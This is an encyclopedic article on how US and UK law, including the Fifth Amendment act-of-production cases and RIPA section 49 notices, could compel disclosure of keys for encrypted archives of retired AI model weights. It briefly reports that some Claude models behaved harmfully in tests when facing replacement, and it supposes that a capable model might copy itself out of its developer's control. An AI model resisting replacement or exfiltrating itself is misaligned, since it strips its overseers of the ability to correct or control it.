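# Compelled disclosure of decryption keys for archived AI model weights

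## Archived model weights, their keys and the legal orders that can reach them

Compelled disclosure of decryption keys is the use of a legal order to make someone unlock encrypted data. The order may require the person to hand over the key, provide the data in readable form, or unlock it themselves, and anyone who refuses may face a fine or prison. Courts and legislatures developed these powers for paper records, suspects' phones and computers, and communications services. The powers can now also reach archives of retired AI models, which developers intend to keep for decades and normally encrypt. Little existing law mentions AI models, so how it applies to these archives must mostly be inferred from older cases.

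An investigator or litigant may have a legitimate need for a retired model as evidence, for instance to test how it would have responded to a user who later came to harm. The owner also has a legitimate reason to keep few readable copies, because a leaked copy can cause harm that no court can undo.

### What developers keep, and for how long

A model's weights are the learned numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that a training program adjusts until the model gives good answers. After training, these numbers are stored in files that are, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone who has the files in readable form and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer's consent, or train it further to remove its refusals. Scripps News reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic, the San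 Francisco company that develops the Claude models, was setting up new computing systems to protect its weights from theft.

Keeping an old model available to the public is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company retires models because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Storing the files costs far less. *Proof of retention*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough estimate for a multi-terabyte model at commodity cloud prices of a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundant copies. That is well under 0.1% of what the model cost to train. A guarded facility would cost more, though probably not enough to make deletion the economical choice.

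On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least the lifetime of the company. "Moving forward" seems to limit the internal group to models put to use after the announcement. The promise does not cover experimental models that were neither released nor deployed for significant internal use. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep the transcripts with the weights.

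Anthropic gave four reasons. In tests, some Claude models had behaved harmfully when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular old models, and researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. The last reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, repeats the promise with two changes. It adds an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and a commitment to try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. The exception covers only deletion, but neither version promises secrecy, and Anthropic could give a court a readable copy of a model while still keeping the weights.

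The first model to go through the whole process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model is still available to paying users of the company's chat service, and to developers on request. The company made no commitment to do the same for every later model. The problem of keys is most serious for models that nobody runs any more, because a model in use must exist in readable form on some working computer. A demand for Opus 3 therefore need not involve an archive.

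There is little evidence that other developers have made similar promises. On 1 May 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the company would keep the weights of GPT-4 "on a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future", as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* recounts. His remark covered only one model and gave no term or conditions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets a minimum notice period of six months before the retirement of generally available models and three months for specialised variants. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights after retirement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the Anthropic promise in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* (2025) and wrote that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at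 other AI labs. Another essay, *Model Weight Preservation is not enough*, expressed hope that other companies would follow. These comments do not rule out a later promise by Google, Meta or xAI. The question hardly arises when a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, since no key is needed to read them.

Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that developers should not promise to keep all model weights if they can foresee having to destroy some. For example, a model might turn out, some time after release, to be extremely capable at building biological weapons or at improving itself. Its developer might then have to destroy the weights, because thieves could steal them or the model could copy itself out. A reader commenting on the essay proposed, as a compromise, keeping the weights in an offline, high-security store where researchers could study the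 model until a set date for permanent deletion. The risk of theft also bears on compelled disclosure, because a readable copy held by a court or agency is one more copy that could be stolen.

The promise to preserve a model for the company's lifetime also requires the company to keep the means of decrypting it for just as long, because encrypted weights without their key are effectively deleted. Throughout that time, some person or group will be able to comply with an order.

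### How an archive is locked

Large archives commonly use two layers of keys.

1. Software generates a random data key for a model, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights with it. The result is ciphertext, which looks like noise. The same data key turns it back into plaintext.
2. A second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The archive can store this wrapped data key right beside the ciphertext, because neither is any use without the wrapping key.
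3. The owner puts the wrapping key somewhere safer than the archive, either inside a hardware security module or in pieces held by several people.
4. To read the weights, the owner uses the wrapping key to recover the data key, and the data key to decrypt the files.

The second layer exists for convenience. To change the wrapping key, an owner has to re-encrypt only some short data keys, not terabytes of weights. One wrapping key can also protect the data keys of any number of models, so disclosing it in response to a court order for "the key" could expose models the order was not meant to cover.

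A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it internally to unwrap other keys. Owners usually configure the device never to release the stored key, so its operators can use the key without being able to disclose it. An order to hand over the key would then, in practice, be an order to surrender the device or change how it works.

The alternative is to split the wrapping key into key shares. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979, and it rests on school algebra. Two points fix a straight line and three points fix a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 7. The owner picks a parabola that takes the value 7 at zero, say

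f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

and gives five people the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of them can work back to the value at zero. The first three, for instance, calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two people cannot, because for every possible key there is some curve that passes through both their points. Real systems use enormous numbers and remainder arithmetic, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing whatever about the key.

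A hypothetical archive holds twenty retired models, each encrypted with its own data key. One wrapping key protects all twenty data keys and exists only as five shares, each held by a different custodian. Any three shares unlock the archive, so the owner can still read the weights if two shares are lost or two custodians refuse to cooperate, but not if three refuse. Anthropic describes a related safeguard on its Transparency Hub, two-party controls on its models, which in ordinary usage means that no one person can get access alone.

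### Four things an order can demand

An order to hand over a key gives access to everything that key protects. In the example, the data key of one model opens only that model, but the wrapping key opens all twenty, including nineteen that may have nothing to do with the case. Three shares together also open the whole archive, though one alone opens nothing. Shares can be limited to a single model only if the owner split each data key separately. The reach of a key order therefore depends partly on a design decision that an engineer may have made years before. Handing over a key is also hard to reverse, because even if the owner re-encrypts its own files under new keys, the old key will still open any copy of the ciphertext that the authorities, or anyone else, already have.

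An order to produce plaintext can be confined to one model. The owner assembles three key shares, unwraps one data key, decrypts one set of weights and delivers them, while the other nineteen models stay encrypted. For email or accounts, such an order is clearly less intrusive than one to disclose keys, since the owner can often pick out the relevant items. Model weights have no relevant portion to pick out, so producing one model's weights in plaintext means handing over a complete working model.

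The third possibility is that the custodian enters the key without revealing it, by typing a passphrase or inserting a token while an officer watches. The officer never learns the secret and cannot reuse it. However, entering the key may unlock more than the order covers. If the key is split among three people, each would have to enter their share, perhaps in three different places.

Finally, the authorities may require a company to build or keep a means of access. In the example, the company might have to issue a sixth share to a government body or keep a whole copy of the wrapping key ready for use. The change would affect every model it archived from then on, even if no one ever investigated it. Critics object that thieves could also use a permanent extra means of access. Supporters reply that, without advance provision, a lawful order may arrive when no one can obey it.

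Legal systems treat demands for plaintext differently from demands for keys, though some instruments cover both. For example, a section 49 notice, a written demand under the UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, can require either plaintext or a key.

### Whom an order can address

Suppose the company keeps one of the five shares in a hardware module at its offices. Its head of security has another, an engineer has the third, a former engineer still has the fourth on a token she never returned, and a law firm holds the last under contract.

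The company is the obvious addressee. It can act only through people, so it obeys an order by instructing them. Here it can gather three shares internally, its own and those of two staff members, so a single order to the company may be enough to open the archive. The outside shares protect against loss and theft, but they give no protection against a court with power over the company unless the company has ensured that it and its staff never hold three shares between them.

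A senior officer such as the head of security has a share and the authority to tell the engineer to cooperate. The engineer has a share but probably no right to release it on his own, and an order addressed to him personally could make his duty to the court conflict with his employer's rules. The former engineer has no authority and no access to the ciphertext, but she can still supply a share. If the secret were a passphrase instead of a token, she might remember it, or truthfully say that she no longer does.

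An outside custodian's position depends on whether its contract obliges it to return the share on request or lets it refuse. Outside custody is likely to become more common if developers want archives to survive them. Mowshowitz pointed out that a promise for the lifetime of one company ties the models to that company's fate, and suggested a commitment that others would take over. Those successors might well be in other countries, where different courts could reach them.

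### The orders and the possible replies

In the United States, a subpoena is an order to testify or to produce documents or things. Courts, grand juries and many government agencies use subpoenas. The recipient searches for the material and can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand before complying. Anthropic says it will comply with valid legal requests for data, such as a subpoena or a warrant, but this statement appears in a passage about terrorist content on its services, so it is a poor guide to how the company would respond to a demand for weights.

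A search warrant is a judge's authorisation for officers to enter a place and take what the warrant describes. They do not need the occupant's cooperation. Officers with a warrant for the example company's data centre could seize the ciphertext of all twenty models but be unable to read any of it. Compelled decryption exists to make such data readable.

A court can fine or jail a person for contempt until they obey an order, but only if they are able to obey it. A custodian who has really lost her share of the key therefore cannot be in this kind of contempt, although she may have trouble persuading a judge that she has lost it.

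The privilege against self-incrimination lets a person refuse to give evidence that could help convict them of a crime. In the United States it comes from the Fifth Amendment and covers testimony, but whether unlocking something counts as testimony is open to argument. The privilege would seem to be of little use to a custodian who has done nothing wrong and holds a share of somebody else's archive.

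The US test of whether someone must produce a thing is whether they have possession, custody or control of it. This can cover things that others hold if the person has a right to obtain them. For the law firm's share, the result would probably depend on the contract. A court could well find that the company controls the share if it can demand the share at any time, but the argument is much weaker if the firm may refuse. This is an inference from a rule that courts made for documents.

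## United States rules for compelled papers and company records, 1906–2000

A company that owns an archived model cannot refuse a US grand jury's demand for it on the ground that the weights would help convict the company of a crime. The Supreme Court set that rule for company books and papers in 1906. Applying it to weights is an inference, but a fairly safe one. The position of the company's staff is less simple, because under the Fifth Amendment no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself", and a custodian may fear that handing over her employer's key would incriminate her personally.

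### Company records and the people who hold them

The collective-entity rule began as an exception to the protection of private papers. In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make two business partners produce an invoice for imported glass, because forcing someone to produce his private papers made him a witness against himself. *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) excluded corporate papers from that protection. Hale, a company officer, had personal immunity, so he claimed the privilege against self-incrimination on behalf of the corporation. The Court rejected this claim because, as it later summarised in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a corporation owes its existence to the state, and the state may demand its books to oversee it.

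That left open whether an officer could plead his own privilege. In 1911 Wilson, a corporation's president, claimed it to withhold company copybooks from a grand jury because he thought they would incriminate him. The Court rejected his claim because he held the books for the company and would have had to give them up to any successor. In a companion case it applied the same rule to a subpoena that named the officer rather than the company.

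The argument from state oversight did not fit organisations that no state had created, so when the Court applied the rule to a labour union in *United States v. White* (1944), it relied on agency instead. Someone who holds an organisation's records does so as its representative and takes on its duties, including the duty to produce them. In *Bellis v. United States* (1974), the Court applied this reasoning to a partner in a three-person law firm that had already dissolved, and said that size made no difference. The partners in *Boyd* would lose today, and the officers of a small foundation that existed only to hold key shares probably would too.

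*Braswell* tested the rule on two companies run by one man. Randy Braswell had traded in equipment, land, timber, oil and gas under his own name before he incorporated. He was president of both companies, and the other directors, his wife and mother, had no authority over the business. In August 1986 a federal grand jury ordered him to produce the companies' records. He could comply without testifying by giving them to the agent who served the subpoena. Braswell argued that the act of delivering the records would incriminate him, but he did not claim that their contents were privileged.

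The Supreme Court ruled against Braswell by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if each person who held a company's records could refuse to produce them, the company would in effect have the privilege that the law denies it. The majority also worried that white-collar crime would be harder to prosecute, because most of the evidence is in company files. Braswell had suggested that the company could appoint somebody else to produce the records, but the majority replied that a substitute would have trouble finding them if only Braswell knew where they were. He had also suggested that he be given immunity for the act of production, but prosecutors would then have to prove that all their evidence against him came from independent sources.

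The custodian gets some protection in return. Because the law treats the handover as the company's act, prosecutors may not tell a jury that the custodian personally made it. If they obtained a key share from the head of security in the example archive and later put her on trial, they could prove that the company produced the share, but not that she delivered it. The protection is weak for senior staff, since a jury may still infer from someone's position that she had the material or knew about it. It might be worthless in a one-person company, where the jury would inevitably guess who produced the records. The majority left open whether the rule applies at all in that situation.

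Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, called the majority's theory a fiction. He argued that even if a custodian had nothing to do with what company papers say, he uses his own knowledge when he searches for them, recognises them and hands them over. The subpoena had named Braswell personally, and the government had told the Court that it often names individuals because it wants "the right to make that individual comply with the subpoena". The majority had conceded that the jury should not be told who handed over the papers. Kennedy saw no reason to hide this if the handover was only the company's act, and if fairness required hiding it, he thought the Fifth Amendment must apply after all. The majority replied that the restriction followed from agency and not from the privilege. Kennedy's argument seems stronger, because an ordinary rule of agency would not normally conceal which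 agent had acted, but the majority's rule is the law.

Under this rule, an official who takes charge of records accepts a duty to produce them, but not a duty to incriminate himself by his own spoken testimony. The Court drew that limit in *Curcio v. United States* (1957), when it overturned the contempt punishment of a union's secretary-treasurer who had told a grand jury that he did not have the union's books and refused to say where they were. This suggests that an archive employee must hand over a company token but may be able to refuse to explain where a missing one has gone. A passphrase that exists only in the employee's memory does not clearly fit either category, and later courts have had to deal with it.

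These cases all involved books and records, and a hardware token is neither. But an employee holds a company's token on its behalf, just as she does its ledgers, so a court that accepts the agency theory would probably extend the rule to tokens and written key shares.

### What a handover can admit

The privilege matters more for people outside the collective-entity rule, such as a researcher who keeps an archive in her own name. For them the doctrine starts with the Supreme Court's *Fisher v. United States* (1976), which covered two cases. Tax inspectors had interviewed a married couple in one and a doctor in the other. Soon afterwards the taxpayers collected their accountants' working papers and gave them to their lawyers. The tax authority then ordered the lawyers to produce the papers.

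The Supreme Court held that ordering a lawyer to produce a client's papers does not compel the client to do anything. It repeated an older formula: "A party is privileged from producing evidence but not from its production." Attorney-client privilege let lawyers refuse to produce existing papers only if the clients could have refused to produce them themselves. By the same reasoning, a company probably does not gain a new ground for refusing to produce a key share by depositing it with a law firm, since the company could not have pleaded self-incrimination if it had kept the share.

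So the Court had to decide whether the taxpayers could have refused. The contents of the papers gave them no grounds to refuse, because nobody had been forced to write them. But handing over papers can itself communicate something, because a person who complies concedes that the papers exist, that she has them, and that she believes they are the ones described. The taxpayers' lawyers lost because the government learned nothing useful from these concessions. Inspectors already knew where the papers were, and the accountants who had written them could confirm what they were. The Court called the papers' existence and location a "foregone conclusion". Admitting possession also posed no realistic threat, because having an accountant was not a crime.

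The government failed with a broader demand in *United States v. Doe* (1984), when it subpoenaed several wide categories of business records from a sole proprietor. The privilege again did not protect the contents of the records. But the lower courts had found that by producing them, Doe would admit that they existed, that he had them and that they were authentic, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding. The government could have overcome the privilege by formally requesting immunity for the act of production, but it had not done so. Justice O'Connor wrote in a separate opinion, which no other justice joined, that the contents of private papers in general had no protection.

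*Doe v. United States* (1988) involved a different Doe. A grand jury was investigating alleged fraud involving oil cargoes, and foreign banks would not release account records without their customer's consent. The government asked a court to make Doe sign a consent form. According to PastPaperHero's *Doe v. United States, 487 U.S. 201 (1988)*, a case summary for law students, the form named no account and did not acknowledge that any existed. His counsel told the Supreme Court that the government wanted the signature only as a "thumb on the scale" in later proceedings against the banks. The Court upheld the order to sign, because an act is testimony only if it explicitly or implicitly asserts a fact or discloses information, and signing this form did neither.

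The ruling could matter to an archive whose outside custodian releases its share only on a named officer's written instruction. A court could perhaps order the officer to sign an instruction releasing "any share held", worded so that the officer admits nothing by signing. This is an inference from a case about bank records, and a foreign custodian might still refuse to honour an instruction signed under threat of jail.

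In a footnote to the 1988 judgment, the Court also said that making someone surrender the key to a strongbox is not testimony, but making him reveal the combination to a wall safe is, because a key is an object and a combination has to come from the owner's mind. *Self Incrimination and Cryptographic Keys*, an article on how the privilege applies to encryption, notes that this remark was dictum, meaning the Court did not need it for its decision. It also questions how firm the distinction is, since a physical key and a combination do the same job, and producing a key could count as implicitly describing its shape. A hardware token blurs the distinction further because it is an object, like the strongbox key, but holds only a number.

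### When a handover tells the government nothing new

The Supreme Court considered broad demands again in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). Webster Hubbell had pleaded guilty to fraud and tax evasion and had promised to help an independent prosecutor with an inquiry into Whitewater, a property company. The prosecutor suspected that Hubbell was not keeping his promise and, while Hubbell was in prison, subpoenaed 11 categories of documents. These included anything that reflected any source of money for Hubbell, his wife or his children since January 1993. Hubbell claimed the privilege, received immunity and produced 13,120 pages. The prosecutor had not been investigating tax when he issued the subpoena, but after studying the pages he charged Hubbell with new tax and fraud offences.

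Federal immunity bars prosecutors from using compelled testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. In United States v. Hubbell (2000), the government argued that it would never need to mention at trial who had produced the documents, and that any businessman could be expected to have such records. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments and threw out the charges. It compared sorting papers into 11 broad categories to answering a long list of questions about what existed and where, and to telling an interrogator the combination to a wall safe. The government had not known of these papers before Hubbell delivered them, and it could not make up for that by showing that businessmen generally keep records.

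Together, *Fisher* and *Hubbell* yield a test for any order to hand something over:

1. List what the person would admit by complying: usually that the thing exists, that she has it, and that it is the thing described.
2. Ask whether the government can already establish each of these facts without her help.
3. If it can, the order compels only a surrender. If it cannot, her compliance supplies the missing fact, and she can refuse where that fact could incriminate her or lead to evidence that does.

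How much the government must know in advance is less clear. The appeals court in *Hubbell* required the government to show that, when the subpoena was issued, it knew with "reasonable particularity" about the documents and who had them. The Supreme Court upheld the result but did not define the limits of the foregone-conclusion doctrine, because it thought the government's case fell outside them wherever they were drawn.

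The test would often favour the government if applied to key shares. A well-run archive keeps a register of which custodian has which token. The company cannot refuse to hand over the register on grounds of self-incrimination, so the government can subpoena it to learn that a share exists and who holds it. Investigators would not need the custodian's word that the share is genuine, because they could combine it with two others and see whether the archive opens. A demand for every key, code or device connected with any AI model would look much more like the one in *Hubbell*. None of this is settled for key shares, and courts have since disagreed over whether the doctrine can apply to memorised passwords at all.

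The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection for Acts of Production* treats *Hubbell* as only the second case, after the 1984 *Doe* ruling, in which the Court applied the privilege to an act of production. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, wrote separately in *Hubbell* that he was willing to reconsider the Court's whole approach to the privilege. He cited eighteenth-century dictionaries and state declarations of rights as evidence that "witness" once meant anyone who gives evidence, including papers. Under that reading, an individual could refuse to surrender even a physical token if it would incriminate her, regardless of what the government already knew. Thomas wrote that the Court had in effect adopted this reading in *Boyd* and later rejected it in *Fisher*. Neither side in *Hubbell* had asked the Court to depart from *Fisher*.

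### Employees who have left

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether former employees can plead the privilege over company records they have kept. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled in 1992 that they could not, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled in 1999 that they could. *Hubbell*, decided a year later, did not resolve the conflict because it concerned a man's own financial papers. Neither appeals ruling binds the federal courts in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

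Earlier Supreme Court cases offer support for both positions. The law firm in *Bellis* no longer existed, yet its former partner still held its papers in a representative capacity, which suggests that the duty lasts as long as the person holds the papers. But the reasoning in *Braswell* depends on the custodian being the company's agent. The former engineer in the example archive no longer takes the company's instructions, so treating her act as the company's would extend that legal fiction further than the Court did in *Braswell*, where the custodian was still running his businesses.

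In the Eleventh Circuit, the engineer would probably have to hand over the token she never returned. She could argue for the protection Braswell received, so that a jury would not hear that she produced it. In the Second Circuit she could claim the privilege, though this would probably not help her much if she forgot to return the token. She has a better claim if she kept it without permission, since by producing it she would admit that she had it, but the claim could still fail if the company's register already showed that she did.

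If the company printed the share and gave it to her, the printout looks like a company record. If she copied the share into a private notebook, she could argue that she held the notebook for herself, and the collective-entity rule then might not apply to her even in the Eleventh Circuit. The number itself would have no protection in either place if she wrote it down voluntarily, before anyone demanded it.

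Prosecutors could also get around a valid plea. They could seek a warrant and take the token without her help, because the privilege covers only what she is made to do. Or they could obtain immunity for her and compel her to produce the token, and still use the share and the weights it helped unlock against the company. A private litigant cannot grant immunity, so a former employee's plea may be a greater obstacle in a civil lawsuit than in a criminal investigation.

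## Disclosure notices under Part III of the UK's RIPA, 2000–2026

Under Part III of the United Kingdom's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA), anyone who knowingly fails to comply with a section 49 notice to unlock encrypted data commits a crime and can go to prison for that alone. The Act covers any electronic data that people cannot readily read without a key. This includes encrypted model weights, although no UK court seems to have ruled on a notice for an AI model.

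Parliament passed the Act in 2000, but Part III did not come into force until October 2007. IT World Canada attributed the delay to police not yet seeing much encryption when the Act passed. While the bill was before Parliament, the campaigner Caspar Bowden repeatedly warned that people could face prosecution for withholding keys despite the privilege against self-incrimination. Other critics feared that police would mishandle companies' data. In *British court*, a report by the European digital-rights network EDRi, the security expert Richard Clayton predicted that police would meet more encrypted material because publicity about the law would teach people how easy encryption tools were to use. A minister promised that a code of practice would deal with keys split among several people, and the present code, the Home Office's *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), does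 so. Courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, but it cannot override the Act.

### The authority needs the ciphertext too

A section 49 notice must concern particular encrypted data that an authority has lawfully obtained or is likely to obtain. For example, the police might have seized a drive under a search warrant or accepted files that someone handed over voluntarily. Because likely possession is enough, officers can ask for permission to give a notice when they apply for the search warrant, but they cannot use Part III to collect keys just in case they turn out to be useful.

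The location of the ciphertext therefore matters as well as the location of the key. If all five custodians of the example archive lived in London and the encrypted weights were in Oregon, UK police could easily serve a notice on the custodians, but first they would need the ciphertext or a realistic prospect of getting it, perhaps through an order against the company or with help from the US authorities. If the company kept a backup in a UK data centre, a search warrant would probably be enough to obtain the ciphertext. If the weights were in London and every custodian lived in Oregon, police could seize the files but might struggle to enforce a notice abroad. These are inferences from the wording of the Act.

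The person giving the notice must reasonably believe that the recipient has a key, and that there is no reasonably practicable way to get the plaintext without a notice. The notice must also be proportionate, and it must be necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime, for the country's economic well-being, or for making some other statutory power or duty effective. The last ground could be important for AI companies because, if Parliament gave a regulator power to inspect models, the regulator could argue that encryption made that power useless without a notice. Private litigants cannot use Part III and would have to ask a court to order disclosure in the ordinary way.

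A developer's best argument may be proportionality. Under the code, an intrusion on privacy is not proportionate if the authority could reasonably get the information by less intrusive means. A developer could extend this reasoning to the security of its weights. If investigators wanted to know how a retired model would have answered a particular user, the developer could offer to run the model for them under supervision and argue that they did not need their own copy. The argument would be weaker if the investigators suspected the developer of tampering with the model or needed to examine the weights themselves.

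### Who can permit a notice

A disclosure notice normally requires a judge's permission. In England and Wales a Circuit judge gives it, in Scotland a sheriff does, and in Northern Ireland the authority applies to a county court judge. Schedule 2 to the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* has several exceptions, which depend on how the authority gets the encrypted data.

| How the authority gets the encrypted data | Who can permit a notice |
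|---|---|
| A warrant from a judge or magistrate | Anyone holding judicial office who could have issued that warrant |
| A warrant from a Secretary of State, such as an interception warrant | The Secretary of State |
| A law enforcement chief's warrant to interfere with equipment | The chief, or the delegate who issued the warrant |
| A statutory power that the police use without a warrant | A police superintendent or more senior officer |
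| An intelligence service's own activity without a warrant | The Secretary of State |
| A voluntary handover to the police | A Circuit judge |

The police can therefore sometimes act without a judge's approval. For example, officers lawfully on a company's premises may have a statutory power to seize a drive, and a superintendent could then permit a notice for its contents. The National Crime Agency, the tax authority and the armed forces have similar powers, which require approval from their own senior staff. Every authority must first get written advice from the National Technical Assistance Centre, a government body that helps investigators with encrypted data, or from another public body that the Secretary of State has approved for this purpose.

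### When plaintext is enough

A recipient who has the encrypted data and can decrypt it normally has to produce only the plaintext, but may hand over a key instead. Under the Home Office code, investigators should ask for plaintext wherever practical, because businesses have a legitimate need to keep their security systems intact.

Under the Act, data is intelligible once it is restored to its condition before encryption. For weights, that would be the original files of numbers. It is less clear whether the company would also have to supply the software that runs the model. The code of practice allows a notice for a key to require "supporting information", including proprietary software that turns unintelligible data into intelligible data. A company could reply that its software does not decrypt anything and that the files were just as hard for a person to read before encryption. The company's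 reading seems more natural, but the Act's definition of "intelligible" is not exhaustive, so investigators could argue for a wider one.

An authority can demand the key itself if a sufficiently senior person gives a special direction. For the police, this is a chief officer, such as a chief constable, who must believe that special circumstances would otherwise defeat the purpose of the notice and that demanding the key is proportionate. To judge proportionality, the chief officer must consider what other data the key protects and how the demand might harm the recipient's business. These considerations would help an archive's owner, since one wrapping key opens every model. Within seven days, the chief officer must report the direction to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers.

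The code gives examples of circumstances in which demanding a key is suitable. The police may suspect the company of a crime, they may already have received plaintext that was obviously incomplete, or the company may be unable to decrypt the data in time in an emergency. Before demanding a key from a financial firm, an authority must notify the financial regulator, which can object that the demand would put customers or markets at risk. The code does not give AI developers similar protection.

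Even after a direction, the recipient can choose which key to disclose, as long as it opens the data in the notice. The company that owns the archive could privately use its wrapping key to recover one model's data key, then disclose only that data key. The code supports this approach in a related situation, letting a recipient disclose a temporary key for a single communication instead of a longer-term key that would give the same access. Owners who give each model its own data key can therefore limit a key demand. Part III cannot make them create a new means of access; the UK has separate technical capability notices for that purpose.

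An authority that receives a key must store it securely, make as few copies as possible and destroy its records of the key when it no longer needs them. The code describes storing keys offline, in a place that no one person can open alone. Under the code, plaintext needs only the care that officers would take with other material they obtain under statutory powers. Stricter protection for keys makes sense for email, where a key might open many messages unrelated to the case. It suits weights less well, because the plaintext is what a thief would want. A company that hands over the plaintext of one model to protect nineteen others would get weaker safeguards for that one.

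The company could try to negotiate better terms, since the code recommends that the authority and recipient agree on how disclosure will take place. The code also allows a company's own technician to decrypt data under an investigator's supervision. A developer might propose that investigators examine the weights on an isolated machine at its offices. However, the code requires plaintext to stay available long enough to meet the investigators' reasonable needs, so a few minutes' access would not be enough.

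### One share counts as a key

Under section 56, a key is any key, code, password or other data that gives access to encrypted data or helps to make it intelligible, "with or without other keys". One share of a wrapping key fits this definition even though it cannot decrypt anything by itself. The code of practice removes most of the remaining doubt by expressly including "split-keys", its term for pieces that combine to form a single key.

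More than one person can also possess a share at once. Someone possesses a key if she has it, if a person under her control has it, or if she has an immediate right to obtain it. A company therefore possesses the shares that its employees hold for it. For a share deposited with a law firm, the contract would matter, as it does under the US control test, but the UK test requires an immediate right. If the firm must wait thirty days before releasing the share, the company has a good argument that it does not possess the share. The police could still serve a notice on the law firm.

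A custodian who holds one share of a key is in some ways worse off than the company. Under section 50, a recipient who cannot decrypt the data without somebody else's key must disclose whatever key she has. Read literally, this rule would make every notice to a single custodian a demand for her share, and the police would not need the special direction they usually need to demand a key. A critic of a draft of the code noticed this problem and proposed that the police normally serve notices on enough custodians to decrypt the data together, so that nobody had to give up a share.

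The present code largely adopts that idea. An authority may serve separate notices on enough holders for them to act together, or serve one holder who agrees to ask the others for help. Demanding the shares is a fallback for when the holders cannot practicably cooperate. The code also says that no notice shall require a key without a special direction, which is stricter than the Act. A custodian could cite the code if the police asked for her share straight away, but if a court found a real conflict between the code and the Act, it would have to follow the Act.

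This would matter a great deal in the example archive, because the company can disclose the data key for one model, but a custodian has only a share of the key to all twenty models.

Section 50 also requires custodians who do not have the encrypted data to disclose the key. The code treats people as having the data if the authority gives them a copy, so the police could supply the encrypted weights and let the custodians return the plaintext instead of the key. This would be slow for a file of several terabytes.

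### Notices go to senior staff first

When a company and one of its employees both possess a key, section 49 requires the authority to give the notice to the company or a senior officer, such as a director, manager or company secretary. The authority may give it to a junior employee only if there is nobody more senior to whom it could reasonably be given. This rule probably protects employees who hold key shares, since the company also possesses those shares. Employees of a partnership have similar protection, which would cover a clerk who holds a share for a law firm.

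The code suggests serving the notice on someone such as the company's legal director or chief information officer. Before serving it, the authority should normally discuss with the company how the demand would affect its business and security. The company may need time to work out whether it can comply and what this would cost. The authority can contribute to the cost.

The rule does not apply where following it would defeat the purpose of the notice. For example, the police could go straight to an engineer if they were investigating the directors. The rule settles only who should receive the demand first. Unlike the US collective-entity rule, it does not decide whether an employee can plead self-incrimination.

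### Refusal, lost keys and secrecy

The usual maximum sentence for knowingly failing to comply with a notice is two years in prison. It rises to five years if the notice relied on national security or on the investigation of indecent images of children. A company can also commit the offence, but a court can only fine it. Someone who misses the deadline has a defence if they could not reasonably have met it and complied as soon as they reasonably could.

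Many custodians will be more worried about receiving a notice for a key they no longer have. If prosecutors prove that someone had the key at any time before the notice, the court presumes that she still has it. To rebut this, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the question of whether she still had it, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had it during the period for compliance. A dated report of a lost token would probably be enough, though a bare statement that she had forgotten a passphrase might not be.

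Under section 50, a person who receives a notice but no longer has the key must disclose any information she has that would make it easier to find the key or decrypt the data. She might have to say where she last used her token or who took it. Unlike the union official in *Curcio*, she could not simply refuse to say where a missing item had gone.

A notice can also require secrecy if the police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority or an intelligence service has the encrypted data or is likely to get it. The requirement must be reasonable to protect an investigation, investigative methods or someone's safety. It binds the recipient and everyone else who learns of the notice. Breaking it carries up to five years in prison, which is more than the maximum for most refusals to decrypt. The recipient may still consult a lawyer.

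Secrecy could be awkward when several people have to unlock an archive together. According to the code, the Act is not meant to punish someone who needs a colleague's help to comply, provided that she tells the colleague about the secrecy requirement. She would be sensible to ask that the notice name the colleagues she may approach, since the Act protects disclosures that the notice authorises.

An archive might also automatically publish a record of each use of its keys. The Act provides a defence if a disclosure notice is revealed by software designed to warn that a key is no longer secure, and the person charged could not reasonably have prevented it. That defence might not cover a log of every routine use of a key.

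### Five employees with one share each

Suppose a UK company gives one share of its wrapping key to each of five employees, any three of whom can together unlock its archive. The police use a search warrant to seize the encrypted weights of twenty models from a British data centre. They want to examine one of the models, and the magistrate who issued the warrant also permits a section 49 notice. The Act and the code would probably apply to this archive as follows.

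1. The police talk to the company and then serve the notice on its legal director. The notice must identify the model, explain why the police need it and set a reasonable deadline.
2. The company possesses all five shares through its employees. It also has its own copy of the encrypted weights, so its duty is to produce plaintext.
3. The legal director asks three employees to combine their shares. Together they recover the data key for the model, decrypt its weights and deliver them. No employee has to give a share to the police.

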